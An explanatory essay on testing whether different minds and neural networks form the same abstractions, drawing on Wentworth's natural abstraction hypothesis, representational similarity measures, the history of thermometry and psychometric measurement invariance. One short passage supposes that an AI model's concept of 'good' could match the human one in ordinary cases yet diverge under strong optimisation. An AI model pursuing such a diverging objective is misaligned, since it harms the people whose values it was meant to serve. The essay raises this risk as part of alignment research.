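# Testing whether different minds and models form the same abstractions

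## What it means for two systems to share an abstraction

An abstraction is a summary that has far fewer dimensions than the thing it summarises but keeps what someone needs to predict other things. The standard example is a gas. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a full description of their motion would take six numbers for each one, three for position and three for velocity. An engineer who wants to know whether a tank will burst works instead with temperature, pressure and volume, and for a given quantity of gas any two of these determine the third.

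Every collision between two molecules in a gas multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities, so a tiny initial error soon wipes out all knowledge of individual molecules. Collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the size of the container, so the observer can still know these. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want), concluded in *The Plan* (2025) that after a short time those few quantities hold all the usable information about the gas's later motion, whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

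Convergence is the claim that different systems (people, animals, neural networks) come to use approximately the same abstractions. For an ideal gas, the argument limits what information any mind could usefully keep, but not the form it is stored in, since one observer might store the temperature and another its logarithm. Most things that people have words for, such as trees or debts, have no conservation law, so whether different systems converge on them has to be tested empirically.

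### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth named the general claim the natural abstraction hypothesis and in 2021 split it into three sub-claims, each testable with a different kind of experiment.

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary of much lower dimension than the system itself. The experiment is to run a detailed low-level simulation of something realistic and measure how many dimensions of information reach its distant parts.
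- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language. The simulation is of the same kind, but now the experimenter checks whether the information at a distance corresponds to objects and properties that a person would recognise.
- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. Here the experimenter trains a predictor or an agent in a simulated environment with known abstractions, then searches the trained system for them.

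Much depends on what "far away" means. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's programme, illustrates the phrase with a mouse fleeing a cat. The movement of each hair on the cat never affects the mouse in a way the mouse could predict, because noise washes it out within a short distance. The cat's position and direction do affect the mouse, and would equally affect a dog or a camera.

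Wentworth considered the first two sub-claims empirical and the third both empirical and mathematical. In 2021 he lacked the tools to test any of them, and he proposed to build those tools, with an "abstraction thermometer" as the eventual goal.

### Useful abstractions and unique ones

Almost everyone agrees that useful abstractions exist. Engineers can describe a computer chip by its voltages and ignore the electrons, or as a logic circuit and ignore the exact voltages, and their predictions lose little accuracy. The strong claim is that there is only one natural set of abstractions, so a mind that summarises the world well has little choice about which ones it uses.

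A spinning gear illustrates the difference between the two claims. One system might track both the gear's rotational velocity and its temperature. Another might track a single mixed quantity, say twice the velocity plus three times the temperature. Changing the two multipliers gives a continuous family of such summaries, each keeping slightly different information. The strong claim holds only if minds almost never use mixtures like these. Chan, Lang and Jenner therefore list several requirements of Wentworth's position: that most systems draw on a common stock of abstractions, that the stock is roughly discrete, that any general-purpose system can learn any item in it when needed (as someone who has never seen snow picks up the concept from a few examples), and that humans and machine-learning models are both among these systems. One can accept the earlier requirements and reject the later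 ones, because two minds could draw on a common stock and still overlap very little.

A 2026 essay, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, defends a position between the weak claim and the strong one. It argues that learners converge when they face similar data and similar pressures, but that the result also depends on how they are built. By analogy, sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because both need speed in water, while squid hunt in the same water without a backbone and look nothing like them. The essay's best evidence comes from image classifiers. A classifier and a person agree about what is an apple in ordinary photographs, but a barely noticeable change to the picture can make the classifier label it a toaster. When Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once, the alterations that still changed their answers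 also made sense to people. An alteration that turns a cloud into a mountain, for instance, adds a dark contour and reuses the white as snow. So classifiers could learn the human-like abstraction, but the standard design did not reliably lead to it.

Two systems that learned from the same data may agree only because they share its quirks. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) therefore treats agreement as stronger evidence when the models had different training data, and stronger still when one was trained on pictures and the other on text. Even then the two have a common source, since people took the photographs and wrote the text. A commenter on the 2026 essay replied that the pressures to predict well and to use little time and memory are close to universal. If those two pressures are enough to produce convergence, which is an empirical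 question, the middle position is barely weaker than the strong one.

### Same predictions, different insides

Two systems can make exactly the same predictions using entirely different internal structures, so behaviour alone cannot establish that they share an abstraction. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, trace this problem of indeterminacy to the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine.

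Quine's example was a sentence in an unknown language. One translator renders it as "There's a rabbit" and another as "There are undetached rabbit parts", and with suitable adjustments elsewhere, both translations fit everything the speakers say and do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he thought this version of indeterminacy could be proved trivially. He was more careful about the stronger version, in which the translations give whole sentences different meanings, and in late works he called it a conjecture. The stronger version is therefore possible, but nobody has shown that it actually occurs.

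The inner structures at issue are often latent variables, which are quantities that nobody observes directly but that a model assumes to explain what is observed. Someone who watches many rolls of a loaded die might explain them by the die's bias, while a second observer might predict the same rolls from two hidden quantities, the mass of a lead weight and its position inside the die. Wentworth and Lorell think that actual minds differ in their latent variables much less than they could. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had not already narrowed down what it might mean. This is good evidence that babies share latent variables with their parents, who have the same kind of brain, but much weaker evidence that a brain and a machine would share them.

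### Why the raw numbers do not line up

Researchers can at least look inside a neural network. A network is a chain of layers, each made of units called neurons. Each layer takes in a list of numbers from the layer before and puts out a new list. A picture enters as pixel values, and the last layer might produce a probability for "dog". The representation of an input is the pattern of activity it produces inside the system, in practice usually the list of numbers from one chosen layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) writes the representations of N inputs in a layer of D neurons as a table with N rows and D columns. In current models, D is many thousands.

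The thousands of numbers in a representation may contain an abstraction, such as a compact summary of what makes something a dog, mixed with much other information. The tests compare representations and then draw conclusions about abstractions, and those conclusions can be wrong even when the measurement is sound.

Nor can anyone simply compare the lists number by number. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so nothing ties the seventeenth neuron of one network to the seventeenth of another, and the two layers may differ in size. The trouble already appears with three objects and two neurons:

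| Object | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (4, 1) | (1, −4) |
| Wolf | (4, 2) | (2, −4) |
| Jellyfish | (0, 5) | (5, 0) |

The second system has the same arrangement as the first, rotated a quarter turn clockwise. In both systems, the dog is 1 unit from the wolf and 5.7 from the jellyfish, and the wolf is 5 from the jellyfish. Comparing positions across the systems would wrongly suggest that they disagree badly, because the first system's dog is 5.8 units from the second system's dog and only 1.4 from the second system's jellyfish. Most tests therefore compare relations within one system with relations within the other. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, described this to Quanta Magazine as measuring "the similarity of similarities".

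### Two senses of invariance

A score based on those distances would be at its maximum for the two systems, because rotation leaves distances unchanged. A similarity score has transformation invariance when changing a representation in a given way doesn't change the score. Which changes a score should ignore is a matter of judgement. Rotation and uniform scaling are common choices, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) argues for ignoring these two but not every invertible linear map, a class that also includes uneven stretching and shearing. If we add a third neuron to each system in the table, then for almost any values, some invertible linear map takes the first system's representations of the three objects exactly onto the second's. A score that ignored all such maps would therefore almost always be perfect. The argument for ignoring them,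 as Klabunde and colleagues recount it, is that the next layer of a network could undo any such map without changing the network's behaviour.

Psychologists use the word "invariance" differently. An instrument, such as a questionnaire, has measurement invariance if it relates to the measured trait in the same way in every group. An arithmetic test written in long English sentences lacks it when some test takers are native speakers and others are still learning English, because the learners' marks partly reflect their English and equally skilled people get different marks. A similarity score can have one kind of invariance without the other. It may be unaffected by rotation but still lack measurement invariance because it is higher for large networks than for small ones, whatever they have learned.

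### What every test has to fix

Any comparison starts with a choice of paired inputs, the items that both systems receive. These might be the same photographs for two image models, or a photograph for one system and its caption for another. The choice can determine the result. A tester who used only ordinary photographs would have concluded that the classifier and the person share the abstraction "apple", because only the altered pictures revealed the difference. Christopher Wolfram, who studies language models at the University of Chicago, told Quanta Magazine that a result on one dataset need not carry over to a more unusual one.

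The tester must also say which relation to compare, and in which layer. The relation could be distances, angles, or only which items are each other's nearest neighbours. These measures can disagree even when two systems hold exactly the same information. Another commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raised the example of colour. A screen stores a colour as amounts of red, green and blue, while a designer may describe it by hue, saturation and lightness. Software converts one description into the other, yet a very dark red and a very dark green are close neighbours in the first and have widely separated hues in the second. Whether the two descriptions count as sharing their colours depends on whether the tester compares information or neighbours.

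A score for how well two systems agree means little without a chance baseline, the score that two unrelated representations would get. With three objects, for example, there are only three distances, so two unrelated systems will agree about which pair is closest one time in three.

The scale also needs a realistic maximum, because two people do not agree perfectly about which animals are alike, and neither do two networks of the same design trained from different random starting values. This maximum, called the same-kind ceiling, is the score that two systems of the same kind reach with each other. For example, a network that scores 0.6 with a person does nearly as well as a second person would if two people score 0.65 with each other. If two people score 0.95, the network is probably missing most of the interesting structure that people share.

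### Why the answer matters

Some reasons for asking whether two systems share an abstraction have nothing to do with machines. Wentworth and Lorell ask when a scientific concept will survive a change of theory, as Newtonian gravity survives as a limiting case of general relativity. They also ask when people from different cultures can be confident that they can translate each other's words.

Shared abstractions matter most in practice for AI, because people want things from it that they can only describe abstractly. They care about their families, their health and the trees in the park, and nobody can write any of these down as an arrangement of particles. If AI systems form the same abstractions as people by default, designers could find the relevant one inside a system and refer to it there. Chan, Lang and Jenner add that if the systems do not, more effort should go into making them use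 human concepts.

Partial agreement may be the most dangerous case. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raises this possibility for moral concepts. A model's version of "good" may match the human one across ordinary situations and still be a somewhat different abstraction. Strong optimisation towards the model's version could then lead to the very situations where the two differ, much as a small, well-chosen change to a photograph of an apple led an image model to classify it as a toaster.

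## How physicists learned to trust thermometers

To check whether a similarity score detects shared abstractions, a researcher needs pairs of systems known to share some, but finding such pairs seems to require a score that already works. Physicists had the same problem with temperature and took more than two centuries to solve it. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, reconstructed how they did so in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A set of NYU lecture slides on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, includes its main arguments and tables.

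### The circle

A mercury thermometer works because mercury expands as it warms. Its maker marks the height of the column in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divides the space between into a hundred equal parts. Those parts represent equal steps of temperature only if mercury expands evenly. Checking that would require plotting the volume of mercury against temperature, which takes a thermometer one already trusts.

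Chang called this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "concerning laws"). It arises when someone wants to know a quantity X but can observe only another quantity Y, and so infers X from a law, X = f(Y). Testing the law requires values of both X and Y, but the values of X are unknown.

Chang illustrated the problem with three thermometers, each marked at 0 and 100 in the way just described:

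| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the mercury thermometer, the middle row is halfway between ice and boiling water, with 50 degrees on either side. The two steps are 44 and 56 degrees on the alcohol thermometer, and 26 and 74 on the water thermometer. Someone who assumes that mercury expands evenly can attribute the other two columns to the uneven expansion of alcohol and water, but someone who assumes that alcohol expands evenly can explain the mercury column in the same way.

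The columns do at least put the rows in the same order from coldest to hottest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, the philosopher Brian Ellis held that independent procedures measure the same quantity if they always produce the same order. Mercury and alcohol meet this condition over this range, but water doesn't, because it contracts as it warms from 0 to about 4 °C.

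One response is to declare one thermometer fluid correct by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* objects that this makes the choice arbitrary and permanent, whereas scientists choose standards partly on evidence and later replace them with better ones.

### Finding points that stay fixed

The marks at 0 and 100 need justifying too. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked thermometers to his own standard. Early candidates for a fixed point, something that always happens at the same temperature, included melting butter, the greatest heat of summer and the cellars of the Paris Observatory.

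A physicist can check a candidate fixed point without a thermometer by using a thermoscope, a tube of fluid with no numbers on it. If the fluid returns to the same mark every time the tube goes into melting ice, the temperature of melting ice is probably constant. People first trusted thermoscopes because they mostly agreed with touch, and then used them to correct touch. Someone who moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into a bowl of lukewarm water will feel two different temperatures, but the fluid in a thermoscope will settle at the same level anywhere in the bowl.

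Boiling water was a surprisingly poor fixed point. A thermometer made in the 1750s by George Adams, instrument maker to King George III, marks two boiling points, one at about 204 °F, where water "begins to boyle", and one at 212 °F, where it "boyles vehemently". The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc found that dissolved air made water boil at a lower temperature. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), he spent weeks shaking a flask to get the air out, and the water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled explosively. In the 1810s the chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 101.2 °C in glass and at exactly 100 °C in metal. Chang (2007), in *The Myth of the Boiling Point*, repeated several of these experiments and easily found differences of 3 °C between vessels.

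All these results came from thermometers whose makers had assumed that water boils at 100 °C. In *If the boiling point is indefinite, how can thermometers be made?* (University of Cambridge), Chang gives three reasons why this worked. Superheated water cools as soon as it starts to boil, so the most extreme temperatures never affected the 100 °C mark. Ordinary carelessness also helped, because dissolved air and slightly dirty vessels make water boil near its usual temperature. And in 1777 a committee of the Royal Society of London recommended putting the thermometer in the steam, whose temperature varied much less than the water's.

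The committee could not explain why. De Luc disputed the theory proposed by its chairman, Henry Cavendish, but accepted the procedure because it worked. In 1842 François Marcet confirmed that steam from water hotter than 105 °C was only a few tenths of a degree above 100. But the University of Cambridge's *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?* describes how, in about 1880, the meteorologist John Aitken showed that steam in dust-free air can cool below its normal condensation temperature without condensing. The steam point had seemed fixed partly because ordinary air is dusty. So a reference case can be good enough to build on before anyone understands it, but it may depend on conditions that nobody has noticed.

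### Regnault's comparability test

Two fixed points on a thermometer don't determine how the degrees between them should be spaced. De Luc compared thermometers by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which should give a temperature exactly halfway between the two. On his scale, which ran from 0 to 80, a correct thermometer would read 40. Mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he chose mercury. But the mixture is exactly halfway only if water needs the same amount of heat for each degree at every temperature. The chemist John Dalton rejected that assumption, and nobody could test it without a thermometer.

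In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed almost no theory of heat. He required comparability: instruments of one type, built differently in incidental ways, must give the same readings. The only substantial assumption is that a body has just one temperature at a time. Regnault compared mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass, using an air thermometer as the common reference:

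| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

The two mercury thermometers agree at 100 and then diverge. Glass also expands when heated, and different kinds expand differently, so the height of the column depends on the glass as well as the mercury.

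Regnault's air thermometers measured the pressure of air held in a container. He filled two of them to different densities, so that one started at a pressure of 763 millimetres of mercury and the other at 583. Up to about 340 °C, their readings never differed by more than 0.3 °C. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100 °C.

Mercury's failure is the firmer of the two results, since thermometers that disagree cannot all be right. Air's success doesn't prove that air expands evenly, because air thermometers could all share the same error, like rulers printed from one faulty template. When Regnault compared an air thermometer with one containing a sulphur gas, the two differed by almost 3 °C at about 320 °C. Chang points out that if several types had each passed the test but disagreed with one another, the test could not have shown which was right.

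Agreement between instruments that work on different principles is stronger evidence, though still not proof. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which converts a temperature difference into an electric current, and got −40.5 °C. According to NYU, six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that. The modern value is −38.8 °C, so all seven instruments read more than a degree too low.

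### Kelvin's scale

The air scale still depended on the behaviour of one substance. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition of temperature that didn't depend on any substance, and found the basis for it in Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. Carnot had argued in 1824 that the work a perfect engine gets from each unit of heat depends only on the temperatures of the hot and cold places it runs between, not on whether it contains air, steam or something else.

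In 1848 Thomson defined degrees so that a unit of heat descending through any one of them would do the same amount of work. His scale matches the air thermometer at 0 and 100, but in his table, reproduced by NYU, 20 on the air thermometer corresponds to 22.2 and 200 to 180.4.

Carnot had assumed that all the heat entering an engine comes out again. Once the physicist James Joule had convinced Thomson that some of it turns into work, Thomson changed the definition. Since 1854 the rule has been that the temperatures of the two places are in the same ratio as the heat taken in at one and given off at the other:

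T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

For example, if a perfect engine takes in 400 joules of heat at the hot place and gives off 300 at the cold place, the hot place has four-thirds the absolute temperature of the cold one. If the cold place is at 300 kelvin, the hot one is at 400.

The 1848 scale is roughly the logarithm of the 1854 scale. Both put bodies in the same order, and neither depends on a particular substance, so the theory narrowed the choice of scales but still allowed more than one. Thomson called the later definition "more convenient", and it nearly matched the air thermometers people already used.

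Nobody can build a perfect engine, but a thermometer filled with an ideal gas, one that obeys the simple gas laws exactly, would show absolute temperature. Joule and Thomson measured how much real gases differ from an ideal gas by forcing them through a narrow opening. Real gases usually come out slightly cooler, whereas an ideal gas would stay at the same temperature. They calculated from the cooling that an air thermometer would be wrong by only 0.41 degrees at 300 degrees above melting ice. This result only partly vindicates Regnault's choice, because Thomson had picked a definition already close to the air scale.

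### Using a faulty instrument to improve itself

To calculate these corrections, Joule and Thomson had to use readings from the uncorrected thermometers. In 1887 Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier dealt with this by repeating the correction. They wrote the behaviour of a real gas as

pv = (1 − φ)RT

where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant, T is absolute temperature and φ is the gas's small departure from the ideal. Experiments gave an estimate of φ:

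φ = 0.001173 × (p/p₀) × (T₀/T)³

Here p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ is the temperature of melting ice. Finding T requires φ, which can't be found without T. One can therefore use the air thermometer's reading as a first guess for T, calculate φ from it, correct the reading, and repeat the process with the corrected value.

This works because the errors shrink quickly. Near the melting point of ice, ignoring φ makes T wrong by about 0.1%, or 0.3 degrees. That error changes φ by only 0.3%, which leaves the corrected temperature wrong by about a thousandth of a degree.

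Chang calls the general process epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. The everyday example in NYU is Chang's own scratched glasses, since Chang can still see the scratches through them. Iteration can fail, so Chang thinks physicists had to show, for each gas, that the corrections keep getting smaller, and that thermometers containing different gases all approach the same scale.

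Philosophers disagree about what such agreement proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a realist view on which different procedures give similar results because they respond to the same facts. Chang argues instead that absolute temperature had no "real" values until someone found a successful way to measure it. Whichever view is right, physicists created some of the final agreement themselves by spending decades adjusting their instruments to one another. Researchers who keep adjusting similarity scores until the scores agree should be cautious for the same reason about what that agreement proves.

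### Three rules for tests of abstractions

The comparison with thermometers is already common in AI research. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, described the "abstraction thermometer" as an algorithm that would reliably identify the abstractions in an environment and write them in a standard format. *What makes a good measurement device* compares thermometers with interpretability tools, which automate the work of examining a neural network's parts to see what they do. The three rules below are more specific and are inferences from the history of temperature measurement.

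A test needs reference cases, which here are pairs of systems that should certainly share an abstraction and pairs that certainly should not. The scores should separate the two groups, and researchers have begun to check whether similarity scores do. Featherston (2008), in *A standard scale of well-formedness*, applied the idea of boiling and freezing points to people's judgements of sentences, but not to abstractions inside networks. The material of the pot affected how water boiled, which suggests choosing reference cases carefully. Different random starting values could likewise affect which abstractions two networks form, even if the networks have the same design and training data and so look certain to match.

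A test should also be comparable in Regnault's sense. For example, a given pair of networks should score nearly the same on two random samples of a thousand animal photographs from the same collection. Agreement between different kinds of score, such as one based on distances and one based on nearest neighbours, would be stronger evidence. Pouillet used more than one kind of thermometer for the same reason. Disagreement between kinds of score is harder to interpret than disagreement between thermometers was, because both scores may be right, as with the two descriptions of colour.

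Finally, a measurement needs an explanation of what its numbers mean. Water at 60 °C is not twice as hot as water at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Similarly, we can't conclude that two networks with a score of 0.8 share twice as much as a pair that scores 0.4, unless a theory of the score justifies that reading. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that anyone who measures an AI system should state which objects and relations the numbers represent, and which changes of scale would preserve their meaning. Perrier mostly has properties such as capability and fairness in mind, so applying the requirement to shared abstractions is a modest further inference.

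### Where the analogy breaks down

A thermometer measures a body by touching it. Heat flows between them until both have the same temperature, so the instrument takes on the quantity it measures. This also means that two bodies each in balance with the same thermometer are in balance with each other. Comparing abstractions involves no such contact, and similarity does not necessarily carry over from one pair to the next. If system A's distances between objects have a correlation of 0.7 with system B's, and B's have a correlation of 0.7 with system C's, then A's and C's may have no correlation.

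Temperature also varies along a single dimension, while abstractions have many. Perrier notes that one AI system may beat another at some tasks and lose at others, so no overall ranking exists. Social scientists have a similar problem with poverty. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that it is too varied for one scale and needs several measures. A test of shared abstractions might likewise have to report several numbers, or cover only one abstraction at a time.

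This difference is real, but hindsight exaggerates it. Aristotle treated hot and cold as contrary qualities. In 1791 Marc-Auguste Pictet put a thermometer at the focus of one curved mirror and a flask of snow at the focus of another facing it. The thermometer's reading dropped at once, as if the snow were radiating cold. Physicists had to work out that heat and cold belong on one scale, so the apparent disorder of abstractions today doesn't rule out a simple structure, though this history gives no reason to expect one.

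The starting point may cause more trouble. Thermometry began with human touch, and a test for abstractions would most obviously begin with human judgements about which things are alike. But a test refined from those judgements could become good at finding human abstractions and miss all the others, which would bias any study of whether machines form the same abstractions as people. Physicists eventually overruled touch, but only because they had instruments that agreed with one another when touch did not.

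Researchers with access to a network can read every number inside it, whereas Regnault could not examine a flask of air so completely. But Perrier argues that researchers can't tell from these numbers alone what the network can do or what its internal states mean. For such properties, Perrier looks mainly to psychology, where researchers infer a hidden trait from a pattern of answers.

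## How psychologists check that a test measures the same trait in different groups

Extraversion is a latent variable, which psychologists infer from how strongly people agree with statements such as "I feel comfortable around people". But a questionnaire gives a score to anyone who fills it in, whether or not the score measures extraversion in them. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) compare this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

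Before comparing two groups, psychologists therefore check whether the trait affects the answers in the same way in both.

### The factor model

The check starts from a model of how a trait produces an answer:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is a person's answer to item i, usually on a scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and ξ is the person's level of the trait. Psychologists usually set the average level to 0 and make one unit equal to one standard deviation. The intercept αᵢ is the typical answer of someone at level 0. The loading λᵢ is how much the answer rises with each extra unit of the trait. The noise εᵢ covers everything else that affects the answer, such as mood or a misread question.

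The model assumes that the noise in one answer is unrelated to the noise in another (local independence), so the trait alone explains why people who agree with one item tend to agree with another. If the answers are standardised too, the correlation between two items should equal the product of their loadings, so items with loadings of 0.6 and 0.5 should have a correlation of 0.3. Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the observed correlations.

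In a questionnaire that covers several traits, each item has a loading on each trait. The best-known model of personality, the Big Five, consists of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Designers of Big Five questionnaires look for items with a high loading on one trait and loadings near zero on the other four.

### Equal answers at equal trait levels

In 1993 the psychometrician William Meredith gave the standard definition of measurement invariance:

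F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the distribution of answers, y is any trait level and g is any group. This means that among people with the same level of the trait, knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their answers. The groups may still differ in the trait itself. For example, one may be far more extraverted than the other.

Nobody can check this directly, because that would require finding people with equal trait levels before having a trustworthy test. Mercury thermometers raised the same difficulty. Psychologists instead fit the factor model to all the groups at once and require more and more of its parameters to be equal:

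| Level | What must be equal across groups | What psychologists may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which trait | Only the general structure of the answers |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the trait goes with other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The groups' average levels of the trait |
| Strict | Also the amount of noise in each item | The averages and the spread of the raw scores |

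The model must first fit each group separately. One common measure of fit, the comparative fit index (CFI), compares the model with one in which all the answers are unrelated, and a perfect fit scores 1. Another, the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), measures how far the model's predictions are from the data, adjusted for the model's complexity, and a perfect fit scores 0. Researchers usually want a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06.

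Psychologists then add the equalities one level at a time. An added restriction can't bring the model closer to the data, so they check how much worse the fit becomes. A common rule of thumb is that a level fails if it lowers the comparative fit index (CFI) by more than 0.01. All these limits are conventions, and results just inside and just outside a limit differ little.

### Same trait, different score

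Suppose that a questionnaire on extraversion has three items, each with a loading of 0.6 in two towns. The intercepts are all 3.0, with one exception. People in the second town think boasting is rude, so the item about success has an intercept of 2.1 there. These are the expected answers of a person in each town whose extraversion is one unit above average:

| Item | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
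| "I talk a lot" | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| "I enjoy company" | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| "I tell people about my successes" | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Average score | 3.6 | 3.3 |

The person in the second town looks less extraverted, although both have the same level of the trait. Someone in the second town would need a trait level of 1.5 to score 3.6. Comparisons within a town are still sound, because an extra unit of extraversion raises the score by 0.6 in both. This questionnaire has metric invariance but lacks scalar invariance.

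A psychologist could notice the problem because the third item is inconsistent with the other two. But if all three intercepts in the second town were 2.1, the answers would look exactly like those from a town with intercepts of 3.0 whose people were, on average, 1.5 units less extraverted. No test of invariance could distinguish these cases, just as Regnault's comparisons could not have revealed an error that all air thermometers shared.

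### Checking one method against another

An error that affects a whole questionnaire may show up when psychologists measure the same trait another way. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and looking at all the correlations. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with other measures of the same trait, which for extraversion might be a friend's ratings or a count of conversations in a week. It has discriminant validity if its scores agree much less with measures of different traits, even those taken by the same method.

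Both are necessary. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, give the example of a new test of "smartness" whose scores closely follow those of intelligence tests and predict success at work equally well. Such a test would have excellent convergent validity but would measure nothing new.

In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the expected relations between a trait, other traits and observable behaviour. A test gains support when its scores show these relations.

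### The Big Five in the Bolivian Amazon

Researchers have found the Big Five personality traits in more than fifty societies, but mostly among literate city dwellers, and often among students. The Tsimane of lowland Bolivia number about 10,000 and live mainly by farming, fishing and hunting. For *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues translated a 44-item questionnaire into the Tsimane language, dropping one item ("has an active imagination") that they couldn't make clear. In 2009 and 2010, a bilingual Tsimane interviewer read the other 43 items aloud to 632 adults, who had on average 1.2 years of schooling. The adults answered on a five-point scale drawn on cardboard.

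The five traits did not emerge in the Tsimane data. The five-factor model had a CFI of 0.716, far below the usual minimum, although its RMSEA of 0.059 was just acceptable. The researchers also rotated the Tsimane loadings to match those of 2,793 American students as closely as possible. The same method could undo the quarter turn between two systems' representations of a dog, a wolf and a jellyfish. After rotation, the average match was still only 0.62, where 0.90 counts as good. Since the basic structure differed, there was little point in testing whether the loadings or intercepts were equal.

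The results also lacked discriminant validity. The interviewer's ratings of how shy each person seemed had a correlation of −0.58 with extraversion scores, as expected, but also −0.51 with openness and −0.50 with agreeableness, so the three scores were measuring much the same thing. Even the expected correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the interviewer had just heard the person's answers.

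Gurven and colleagues tested whether the way people answered the questionnaire could explain the poor fit of the five-factor model. Unfamiliarity with questionnaires did not seem to explain it, because the model fitted no better among people who had been to school or spoke Spanish. The Tsimane tended to agree with every item about as much as Germans with little schooling did, and correcting for this tendency did not improve the fit. Removing the 16 items on which agreement indicates a low level of the trait raised the match with the American students to 0.76, still well short of 0.90. When 430 adults answered about their spouses instead of themselves, the CFI fell to 0.523.

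The answers suggested two broad traits, one about getting on well with others and one about hard work. Similar pairs appeared when people described themselves and when they described their spouses. A later analysis of the Tsimane data, *How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?*, identified a single general factor, so even the number of traits depends on the level of analysis.

It is hard to say whether the Tsimane's personalities are organised differently or the questionnaire failed to measure them. Answers to "is reserved" and "is talkative" were positively correlated, and the researchers think people took "reserved" to mean modest. Similar misunderstandings of other items could have hidden some of the five traits. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review, reports stronger evidence for the Big Five elsewhere, with metric invariance across 31 countries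 for every trait except neuroticism. The safest conclusion is that the Big Five is a structure widely shared among the kinds of people psychologists usually study, but has not been shown to be universal.

### Do valid comparisons need invariance?

Scalar invariance often fails in studies of many countries. The usual textbook rule is that researchers should not then compare the countries' averages, but some methodologists reject it.

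Their first argument is that an average can be meaningful even when its parts differ. A drug trial can report an average benefit even if the drug helps some patients more than others. Similarly, the average difference between two groups on a questionnaire can be meaningful even if the groups differ more on some items than on others. A different set of items would change the result, but the set is often fixed.

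The second argument is about what to do when invariance fails. In the example of the two towns, dropping the item about success removes the difference between them, while keeping it leaves a difference of 0.3. Dropping it is right if boasting has nothing to do with extraversion, but throws away a real difference if boasting is part of extraversion. Statistics can't settle this, because it depends on what the researcher means by extraversion. More sophisticated corrections also rest on assumptions, such as that a few items are badly biased and the rest are fine. Bratt (2025) argues in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* that invariance is valuable, but that not every comparison of countries strictly requires it.

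*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) goes further and puts the nomological network first. Its test case is an eight-item scale, given in 30 countries, of how fair and legitimate people think their society is. The scale fails scalar invariance. It does worst in countries such as Serbia and Lebanon, where most people agreed that the system was unfair, which left little variation for a factor model to explain. Yet the countries' raw averages correlated at 0.60 with an index of the quality of government. A statistical adjustment meant to bring the data closer to invariance shrank the standard deviation of these averages from 0.70 to 0.14 and weakened their relation to the quality of government.

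Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*, argued that failures of invariance do not affect a scale's relations to other variables. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that checking countries' averages against outside facts already assumes that the averages are comparable.

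The reasoning is circular, as this objection says, but not completely. Random errors in the averages would weaken their correlation with the quality of government, so a correlation of 0.60 is some evidence that the averages are meaningful. However, the errors could themselves be related to government, as they would be if people in badly run countries used the answer scale differently. The correlation also doesn't show that any single country's average is accurate. India had a high average on the scale but low values on the outside measures, and this mismatch might be real or might be a measurement error.

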